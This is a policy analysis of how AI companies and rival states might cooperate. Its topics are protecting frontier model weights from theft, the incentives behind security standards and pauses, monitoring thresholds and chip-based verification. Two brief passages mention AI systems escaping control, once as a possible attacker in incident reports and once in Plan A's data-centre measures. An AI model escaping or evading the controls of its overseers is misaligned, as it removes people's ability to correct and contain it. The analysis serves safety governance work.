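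In this case a standard could work without penalties, because each company would only need to be confident that the other will comply. But if protection costs 40, a company can save at most 30 by investing, so neither invests, although both would rather pay 40 than 51. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the standard needs a penalty. A fine above 10 would stop a company from breaking a standard that its competitor follows, and a fine above 19 would make protection worthwhile whatever the competitor did.

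These costs exclude the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else, such as the victims of cyberattacks. Counting that harm would justify more security than even two cooperating companies would buy.

Heal and Kunreuther look for the smallest group of firms whose investment in security would lead all the others to invest, and sometimes that group is a single company. With three companies and the same chance of theft, protection saves a company 14.7 if neither competitor has it, 21 if one does and 30 if both do. If protection costs 20, one company's investment leads the second to invest, and then the third. If it costs 25, two companies have to invest before the third will. Anthropic's security work in 2026 could therefore lead its competitors to do more, but only if strong security is fairly cheap.

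The original game assumes the danger strikes regardless of who is protected, as a fire would. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) adapts the game to deliberate attackers, who choose their targets. Suppose a thief who finds A's weights protected turns all its effort on B, and still succeeds 51% of the time. Protection by A alone then achieves nothing. But being the only unprotected company also becomes more dangerous. If B has invested, A now saves 51 by doing the same, so the two could keep up a standard without penalties even at a cost of 40, provided each was more than 78% sure that the other would invest.

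All of this depends on the companies having comparable models. If A were far ahead, a thief would gain less from stealing B's model, and A would have more reason to protect itself whatever B did. The argument for a standard is therefore strongest for companies whose models are nearly equal, as those of the top US companies are.

### What happens to speed

Companies in a race may mind the delay from security work more than its cost. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* offers a way to estimate how much a delay reduces a lab's chance of winning. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%. If none is ahead, each has a 33% chance of winning. By this formula, if only one lab spent three months on security, its chance would fall to about 29%, but if all three did, each would still have a 33% chance.

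A shared security standard can remove the competitive disadvantage of investing in security, but labs would still have a reason to race. A lab that has met the standard gains as much as before by getting ahead, and it may look for other ways to make up the time it spent on security.

Gan's results for safety research show how this could happen. When every lab has to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the labs raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would have fallen further if they had kept capability research at 50%. The model probably exaggerates this response because its labs earn nothing from serving customers. They therefore leave no computing power for customers, which no real company could afford to do.

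### Rivals outside the standard

If only US companies adopted a standard, they would all lose time to China, but they would still gain overall if it prevented enough copying. In Gan's model of catch-up times, halving diffusion gained the leader about three months, so a standard that immediately halved diffusion would justify a one-time delay of up to about three months. A standard that prevented only theft, and not copying through distillation or hiring, would justify a shorter delay.

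A permanent slowdown is harder to justify because it would eventually erase the US lead if China didn't slow down too. If a rule slowed research by 10% in both countries, Chinese companies would need 6.7 months to cover a gap that takes them six today, so the US lead would grow slightly. US companies could accept the most burdensome measures more easily if China adopted them too.

People who doubt that the industry can slow down often point to China. Pankit Desai, who heads a cybersecurity company, said that China might go ahead if the United States stopped (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*). This objection is weaker against a security standard than against a slowdown, because better security also limits what the follower can take from the leader.

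A US developer that stayed outside the standard would be a more serious problem. If its model were comparable to the members' models, a thief could steal that one instead, despite the members' spending on security.

### Would it protect the incumbents?

Security has large fixed costs. Anthropic could move 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but many startups don't have that many. A standard written by the leading companies could also require whatever they already do, leaving newcomers to catch up.

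A standard could avoid much of this by covering only models near the frontier. Developers that can afford to train such a model can usually afford to protect it, and the theft of a weaker model does little harm.

Fewer competitors might make the race safer. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability research when two compete, 50% when three compete, and 95%, the most they can, when four or five compete. The risk of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. But the model has no prices, so it doesn't measure what customers would lose if a standard kept new companies out.

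Developers that publish their weights have a stronger complaint, because they can't both publish a model and protect it from copying. A strict standard for frontier weights would in effect ban open-weight frontier models.

Gan also finds a benefit of openness that security would remove. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow down to the pace they would choose together. Real publication falls well short of this, because labs release findings late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The result still supports the worry that secrecy gives labs more reason to race.

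Competition law is another obstacle. US authorities judge joint work on standards case by case, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. An agreement on how to protect model weights should be easier to defend than one on how fast to build models, because it doesn't directly limit what companies can sell.

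### What existing rules say about weights

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying. The law sets no minimum security level, so a company could comply with security well below SL3. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, far less than the cost of serious security.

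SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign agency secretly copied a company's weights, the company might not have to report it under that rule.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains how companies can comply. Signatories state which attackers they aim to stop, which must include at least outside criminals and insiders, and choose defences to match. They also agree to report serious breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days.

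The code's security commitment does not apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one. This fits the interdependent-security game, in which a company gains little by guarding what a thief can get elsewhere. But it means that releasing a powerful open-weight model can reduce the security required of other companies.

Some companies' frameworks depend on what competitors do. In 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind argued in its Frontier Safety Framework that one company's security benefits society much less if others don't match it. Such clauses are reasonable for each company, but if one company relaxed its security, a second could cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third could cite both.

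### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The one-page document commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment
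- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

None of the four layers includes protecting weights from theft. The first does cover cybersecurity, but it deals with what a model might do to others. Under the first layer, companies should monitor their models in several areas, including cybersecurity, and make sure that the models don't break into other systems.

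The Accord also doesn't set a common level of protection. The auditors check whether each company's controls work as that company intended, so two companies could pass with very different security. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the Accord contains no penalties, auditor qualifications, testing methods or duty to publish the results. Competitors have little reason to trust each other more if they can't see each other's audits.

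The companies have since accepted some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

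These arrangements could still support a security standard later. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for auditing standards. If the forum agreed on a minimum level of protection for model weights, the auditors could check it as part of their audits.

Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race, because it leaves each lab's speed alone. The argument turns on how much safety a lab must gain from a month's delay before it accepts one. Gan measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period of development. If three labs decided together, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for getting their profits a month later. A lab deciding alone demands 8.3 points, for two reasons:

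- It counts only a third of the danger it creates, so it needs three times the reduction, or 0.75 points.
- It could lose the prize to a rival, which adds another 7.5 points.

In the model, a common rule on research would lengthen the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one lab followed the rule, the risk would fall to 57%. Audits change neither the length of this period nor the risk.

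These figures come from a scenario, and the size of the second effect follows largely from Gan's assumption that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. The pressure to race is also much weaker if the danger is smaller. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25%, a lab demands 1.7 points instead of 8.3. But the basic argument doesn't depend on exact numbers. An agreement that doesn't reduce what any lab gains from speed is unlikely to slow any lab down, and a security standard alone would have the same limit.

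### What the companies have proposed

In his September essay, Amodei proposed common rules in three parts. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The US government would grant waivers from competition law so that companies could set safety standards together. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies wouldn't speed up while American ones slowed down.

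Anthropic immediately committed to the first part and planned to give the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

Evaluators working inside several companies could make a security standard more credible, because they could see whether staff follow the rules every day instead of only during an audit. But each evaluator would also be another insider whom a foreign agency could bribe or threaten, and one who worked at several companies could leak insights from all of them. Evaluators would therefore need the same vetting and access limits as employees.

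The US president's new AI task force will examine whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its report is due around the start of February 2027. A company that hides a theft leaves its competitors exposed to the same thief, so compulsory reporting could help even if labs didn't have to meet a minimum level of security.

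### What could rival states share?

The interdependent-security game also applies to states. If terrorists stole a model that could help them build a biological weapon, both the United States and China could suffer, whichever country's company had lost it.

Rivals have helped each other with security before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that both sides gained from preventing an accident, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

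They also identify four ways cooperation on AI safety could backfire. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or let a hostile partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software the two countries build together. They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may suit rivals best.

General methods for protecting weights should pass these tests easily. RAND has already published its list of attack vectors and its five security levels, so discussing them with Chinese experts would reveal little. Details of how a particular data centre defends itself are riskier to share because they would help a thief.

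Checking a rival's protection is harder, since an inspector who finds a weakness can also exploit it. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem. It let members fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, but the observed country could inspect the plane first or supply its own, to ensure the plane carried only the agreed sensors.

Inspectors could test AI security by trying to copy a decoy out of a test system with the same defences as the real one. The decoy would be a meaningless file as large as a real model's weights, so inspectors would learn whether it got out, but nothing about the model. If the file got out, the test would still reveal a weakness, which the host country would want to fix before anyone reported the result. The host could also guard the test system better than the real one.

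The two countries could instead write a common standard and let each use its own auditors. This would expose much less, but each country would have to trust auditors who answer to its rival's government.

Incident reports are most useful when the attacker is a criminal group or an AI system that has escaped control, because the same attacker may try the other country next. They are much less useful when the suspect is the other government, because sending a report would amount to an accusation and would reveal what the victim had noticed. Countries could start by reporting attacks that neither suspects the other of ordering, and leave out technical details until they have fixed the flaw.

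### Does helping a rival's security help it compete?

A country with secure models keeps more of the benefit if it wins the race and has less to fear from sabotage. Better security might also encourage Chinese companies to stop publishing their model weights, which would deprive American researchers and businesses of useful models.

A shared standard would probably have little effect for now, because Chinese companies publish most of their models anyway and strong security would slow them down too. In the earlier example of theft after a race, securing the follower's AI did no harm once the leader's was secure, so a leader that wants to help secure a rival's models should secure its own first.

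The two-company table can show when such help is worthwhile. Suppose A and B are now states, the thief is a terrorist group, and protection costs 40. A has protected its models, but B hasn't, because protection would save B only 30. A's expected cost is therefore 70, with 40 for protection and 30 from a possible theft in B. If A shares methods that cut B's protection cost to 25, B will protect its models and A's cost will fall to 40. A benefits unless the help strengthens B as a competitor enough to cost A more than 30.

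That condition is easiest to meet for methods that are already public and for models whose theft would endanger both countries. It is hardest to meet if B is close to overtaking A, or if the help includes advanced chips with built-in security, which B could also use to train better models.

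## When would an agreement between rival states hold?

An agreement to slow down would hold only while each state could detect a secret breach in time to respond, and while the agreement's benefits outweighed the burden of monitoring. It would be harder to keep than a security standard, because a state that cheated successfully might win the race.

### What Plan A would require

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is Plan A, published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They continue at a controlled pace until 2035, pause when AI matches the best human experts, and start again in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explained its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

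- **Buy time.** Neither country lets AI systems rapidly improve AI.
- **Make research transparent.** Developers publish how they train their models, but customers' use stays private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since it began.

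Both countries would enforce the deal by controlling chips. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, says the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project thinks they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous breakthrough.

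Gan's equations for research speed support this estimate, but only if the hidden stock of chips can't grow. A secret project with 1.5% of the leader's computing power, all of it used for research, would take about 15 years to make the progress the leader makes in 18 months at full speed. If the project could double its computing power every six months, it would take about three and a half years. Controlling new chips may therefore matter more than finding every old one.

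The fourth principle deals with a danger that the pause creates. Computing power would keep growing, so if the deal broke down, the race that followed would be much faster than the one it had prevented. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this could make matters much worse if AI would otherwise have developed gradually. Plan A would let each country hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or would put those data centres in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

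Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even then, Kokotajlo expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. China has reason to sign because it is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. A reply from Plan A's side, posted under the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, concedes that this reason would weaken if China caught up, although the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. The critique objects that Plan A explains how the countries would watch each other but not how they would make decisions together. For instance, they would have to agree on how far to raise the limit on capability, and a dispute over that could end the deal even if neither country cheated.

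### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they haven't agreed to slow its development. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

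When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, by Bessent's account, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding is even less specific than the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, which had published terms.

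Trump used the same trip to reject "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent as saying that American companies had to keep their lead and that the United States was tightening its limits on chips. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi are due to meet within days for the fourth time this year.

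MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend that the two countries exchange technical practices rather than negotiate anything like an arms control treaty. The talks would cover shared dangers such as cyberattacks and leave out export controls. They won't stop either country from racing, but they could prepare for a later agreement. For example, a channel for discussing incidents would let a government ask about a suspicious finding before reacting to it.

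### How much monitoring would deter a secret advance?

A pause could reduce the danger a great deal if both countries kept to it. In Gan's main scenario, a mutual pause with continued safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27% if it lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24 and 2.3% if it lasts 36. But if each country remains dangerous until it reaches the final milestone itself, a 24-month pause still leaves a risk of 79%.

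Gan also asks whether two countries would keep such an agreement voluntarily. Each country can pause or advance, and the cells give the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The payoffs are based on simple assumptions. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one advances alone and gets it all. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, while a country that advances secretly without a response from its rival gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2.

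Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both advance. Monitoring makes a secret advance risky because, if inspectors discover it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only 1.0, the payoff from a contested race. The threat to restart is credible because the waiting country also gets 1.0 by racing, but only 0.6 if it keeps waiting.

Let *q* be the chance that a breach escapes discovery for long enough to succeed. Cheating is then worth 3.2*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2.2*q*. Complying is worth 2.5, so cheating doesn't pay if

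*q* ≤ 1.5/2.2, or about 68%.

A 32% chance of discovery is therefore enough to deter a breach. The discovery must come within the response window, *w*, which is the number of months in which the other country can still answer. If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance that they find nothing within the window is exp(−*mw*). Setting this equal to 1.5/2.2 gives the least monitoring that deters a breach:

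*m* = ln(2.2/1.5) / *w*, or about 0.383/*w*.

With a window of 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.032 discoveries a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breach. Even so, the chance of an early discovery is high enough to deter a breach.

Monitoring also has a cost, which Gan sets at 27*m* for each country. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay more than 1.5. This limits *m* to 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. The least monitoring that works equals the most the countries will pay for when

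0.383/*w* = 0.056, which gives *w* = 6.89 months.

If the response window is too short, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth, and the countries go back to racing.

Enough monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 1.0 by cheating too. If it complies, it gets 1.0 only when inspectors discover the breach in time, and 0.6 otherwise.

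Gan's payoffs also imply how much the countries need to trust each other. If cheating has a 32% chance of being discovered, complying is worth exactly as much as cheating on a rival that complies, so any doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. If the countries paid for a 40% chance of discovery, each would need to be only 57% sure that the other was complying. They could afford this at the start of the pause, but the most they would pay at that point buys a 49% chance, so a determined cheat would still succeed about half the time.

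### Why the agreement has a clock

During a pause, the two countries' capabilities stay fixed, but their computing power keeps growing. The later a follower cheats, the faster it can do research and catch up, so the leader has less time to respond. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every year.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
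|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries would keep the agreement at month 18 but not at month 24. The window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. The leader's visible lead is the same then as on the first day, so a government that watched only the capability gap wouldn't see the agreement weakening.

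Several changes move the date. The second column gives how long the follower must need to catch up for the agreement to hold.

| Change | Catch-up time needed | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
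| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.9 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |

Cheaper monitoring helps because the countries can buy more of it. Matched safety research, where the agreement commits the follower to do as much as the leader, helps by making cooperation safer. Gan estimates that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Pausing is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and the countries will spend more to prevent it. The benefit remains even if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by up to 27%.

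All these dates fall well short of Plan A's five-year pause. By Gan's equations, the follower's window would shrink to about two months after four years. Plan A's provision for destroying new computing power matters because the window shrinks as chips are added during the pause. If a country that cheated lost those chips at once, the window would stop shrinking. But the rival would have to discover the breach before using the kill switch, and each country would have to accept that an adversary could shut down much of its economy.

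Politics could end an agreement sooner. Alexander points out that the US–Russian nuclear treaties START and New START lasted for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

### How firm are these dates?

Gan chose most of the inputs for illustration. No evidence establishes the value of survival or control, the cost of monitoring or the risks in the payoff table. The game also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, that discovering cheating always restores an even race, and that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. The last assumption is doubtful. In Gan's own scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day of the leader's three-year pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting.

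Cooperation would have to end much earlier if China depends less on American work than Gan assumes. In the case that better fits estimates of China's computing power, the response window starts at 9.1 months, and cooperation can last only until month 8. If the follower matched the leader's computing power but was still six months behind, the window would start at 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin unless monitoring became cheaper.

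If two countries have equal capability, either would be ahead as soon as it cheated, so the agreement depends on how large a lead must be to decide the race. If the lead must equal 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If six months is enough, no agreement is possible at the main example's monitoring cost.

A more dangerous race can also make an agreement harder to enforce. The table of payoffs assumes that a race has a 40% risk of catastrophe, half the risk in Gan's main scenario. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so the risk of being caught wouldn't deter it. Racing would become safe enough for the leader to threaten it only after six months of safety research, and the agreement could then hold until month 10.4. But if a race has only a 28% risk, the countries gain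 so little from pausing that cooperation lasts only days at the original monitoring cost.

Fear of disaster makes countries want an agreement, but it also weakens their threat to start racing again if a rival cheats. A government that fears the race too much to restart it would need another response, such as sanctions or the destruction of computing power.

### Could the chips enforce the agreement?

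An agreement could hold without threats between rivals if the chips themselves prevented a breach. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a security processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or block work that broke agreed rules. A protective enclosure would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it.

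Aarne and Petrie's model of stability is simpler than Gan's. It treats both compliance and outcomes as all-or-nothing, and they conclude that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions. Gan's game adds the response window, which can make an initially stable agreement fail later. In this game, if chips that block forbidden work reduced the expected payoff of an unanswered breach from 3.2 to 2.9, the critical window would fall from 6.9 months to 4.3. If the chips reduced the payoff below 2.5, the countries wouldn't need to monitor each other to deter a breach.

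An agreement that relies on AI chips depends on both sides trusting them. Aarne and Petrie think that existing commercial security designs often wouldn't be strong enough, because chip companies hurry to release products. A state might also suspect a hidden backdoor. For example, people have long speculated that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. They could also give each chip two processors, one from each side, and have the chip lock if the two disagree.

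Inspectors would still need to look for tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. In Gan's game, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a breach, and this sampling rate gives that chance when about 380 devices are compromised. Training a frontier model in secret would require compromising many more devices than that.

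Stealing a finished model might take only one compromised device, according to Aarne and Petrie. Randomly checking one in 1,000 devices would then have a 0.1% chance of catching that device. Random checks can therefore deter secret training much better than they deter theft.

### What if the leader pays the follower to hold back?

Monitoring alone may not keep the follower in an agreement. If the follower expects to do badly in a race, it also has little bargaining power, and an agreement that preserves its weak position may not be worth keeping. One solution is for the leader to share knowledge in return for restraint. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager call this the "IAEA solution", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and inspects them to check that they aren't building weapons.

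The leader could extend an agreement by promising the follower an equal share of strategic control. In an original example using Gan's formulas, the leader would get 60% of control in a race. If the agreement preserved that advantage, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, so cooperation could last only until month 2.9. With equal shares, it could last until about month 17. The leader's payoff from cooperating would fall from 2.86 to 2.5 before monitoring costs, but it would still be about twice the 1.24 it would get from racing.

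What the leader shares also matters. Knowledge of how to build stronger models would help the follower catch up and so shorten the response window. Access to finished services or a share of the profits would help it catch up less. In Gan's model, safety knowledge doesn't speed up the follower, and it can greatly reduce the danger. In the version where each country stays dangerous until it reaches the final milestone, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader would fall from 94% to 47% if the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety.

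In practice, safety research is harder to separate from capability research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. In Stafford's earlier model with Trager and Allan Dafoe, making a technology safer could also make states more willing to deploy it. The exchange works best if the follower first gives up something that inspectors can check, because the leader can't take knowledge back after sharing it.

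Plan A includes a much larger bargain, in which both countries would raise the limit on capability together, make the resulting AI systems available worldwide and give other countries a share of the wealth. This would remove much of the follower's reason to cheat, but the leader would have to give up its lead. A US government that wants to win would find that harder to accept than the inspections.

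### Can inspectors check a secret data centre?

Inspection can reveal what a state most needs to protect. According to Gan, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency that shows compliance can also threaten security. An inspector who verifies an AI company's training work might learn its algorithmic insights, and a rival that installed a monitoring device in a data centre could use it to steal model weights.

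Gan's monitoring cost doesn't include this danger. Suppose accepting inspectors exposes each country to a loss worth 0.5, however often they visit. The agreement is then worth only 1.0 more than racing, before the cost of monitoring. The critical window rises from 6.9 months to 10.3, and cooperation fails before month 6 instead of at month 18.9. If the loss is above about 0.64, the agreement can't start. Limiting what inspectors see could therefore be as valuable as reducing the cost of monitoring.

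Strong security can also hide a breach of the agreement. A locked data centre that sends almost nothing out helps protect model weights, but it is also a good place to train a forbidden model. Permitted work makes such training harder to detect. Under a pause, companies would still serve customers and do safety research on the same kinds of chips, so activity at a data centre wouldn't be enough to show that a company was cheating.

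Researchers have proposed several ways to check compliance without making countries reveal everything. The simplest is to count chips. Inspectors could start immediately if countries let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They would install cameras to check that the chips weren't moved. Inspectors would learn how much computing power a country has, but little about its models. Chips that could report their own locations would reduce the need for visits.

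Checking how a country uses its chips is more intrusive. The draft treaty article *Chip Use Verification* would have operators declare what their chips are doing. Inspectors could compare these declarations with measurements of power, heat and network traffic, then rerun some of the declared work at an international facility. If the results matched, the operator had probably told the truth about that work. But rerunning a training job requires its code and data, which the company wants to keep secret.

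*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes running declared work in a data centre that both sides have checked and trust. Inspectors would learn whether the work complied without seeing the code or weights. The data centre would hold secrets from both countries, so it would need extremely good protection. The report estimates that, with serious effort, governments could use specially built hardware to verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years.

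| Method | Main thing it verifies | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and watching them on camera | Declared chips stay in place | Possible now, with access |
| Location reports from the chips | Chips stay in place between visits | Needs trusted chip mechanisms |
| Rerunning declared work in a jointly trusted facility | Operators describe their work honestly | A few years of serious effort |
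| Chips that enforce rules | Forbidden work can't run | Basic versions fairly soon, high assurance later |

Alexander estimates that Plan A's monitoring technology would take one to two years. According to 80,000 Hours, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) believe that the chip-based treaty they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they say that the political will doesn't exist. Political will may depend partly on technology, though, because a government is less likely to accept inspections while the only available methods would expose its companies' secrets.

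Plan A avoids much of the conflict by making frontier research public. A company with no secret methods has little to fear from inspectors, and a rival can more easily notice a project that isn't publishing its work. But secret projects could read the published research too. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader warned that open research might produce an algorithm efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware, which controls on large data centres wouldn't cover. The reader wanted to limit advanced knowledge to vetted researchers, with American and Chinese officials watching each other's labs. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know about such an algorithm and could each use it in secret.

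### How does weight security support an agreement?

A state that promises not to build a more capable model could still gain by stealing one. Monitoring designed to detect training might miss the theft, because copying weights doesn't take thousands of chips or months of electricity. Preventing theft therefore addresses a risk that inspections can miss.

The gap would be largest if a leader and a follower agreed to pause at their current levels. The leader has as long to respond as the follower needs to catch up, and a successful theft would cut that time almost to zero. The agreement would then depend on how long the follower needed to turn equal capability into a decisive lead. A follower with fewer chips would need longer, so limits on chips would still help after a theft.

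A pause also makes stolen weights more valuable, because a stolen model would stay at the frontier until the pause ended. Spies would have the whole pause to steal the leader's model, so the leader would need strong security before the pause began.

Security against slower leaks also helps by lengthening the response window. In Gan's equations, halving diffusion moves the last month of cooperation from month 18.9 to about month 23. Plan A instead increases diffusion by publishing research, which makes sense only if both countries are willing to become equals and rely on other safeguards. A more limited agreement that let the United States keep its lead would depend more on keeping American insights secret.

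Even Plan A keeps model weights under guard. Its most sensitive data centres would have network connections so slow that copying out a model would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These measures are also meant to stop an AI system from escaping. If companies in both countries had equally capable models, neither government would gain much capability by stealing the other country's. But a government or criminal group might want a copy to run without safeguards outside the monitored data centres.

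A theft of model weights could also make hidden chips dangerous. With stolen weights, a secret project could skip the 15 years of research it would otherwise need and use its few chips to run AI that matches top experts. It could run only a few copies, and further progress would be slow, but the agreement's limits on computing power would protect the other side much less than its inspectors believed.
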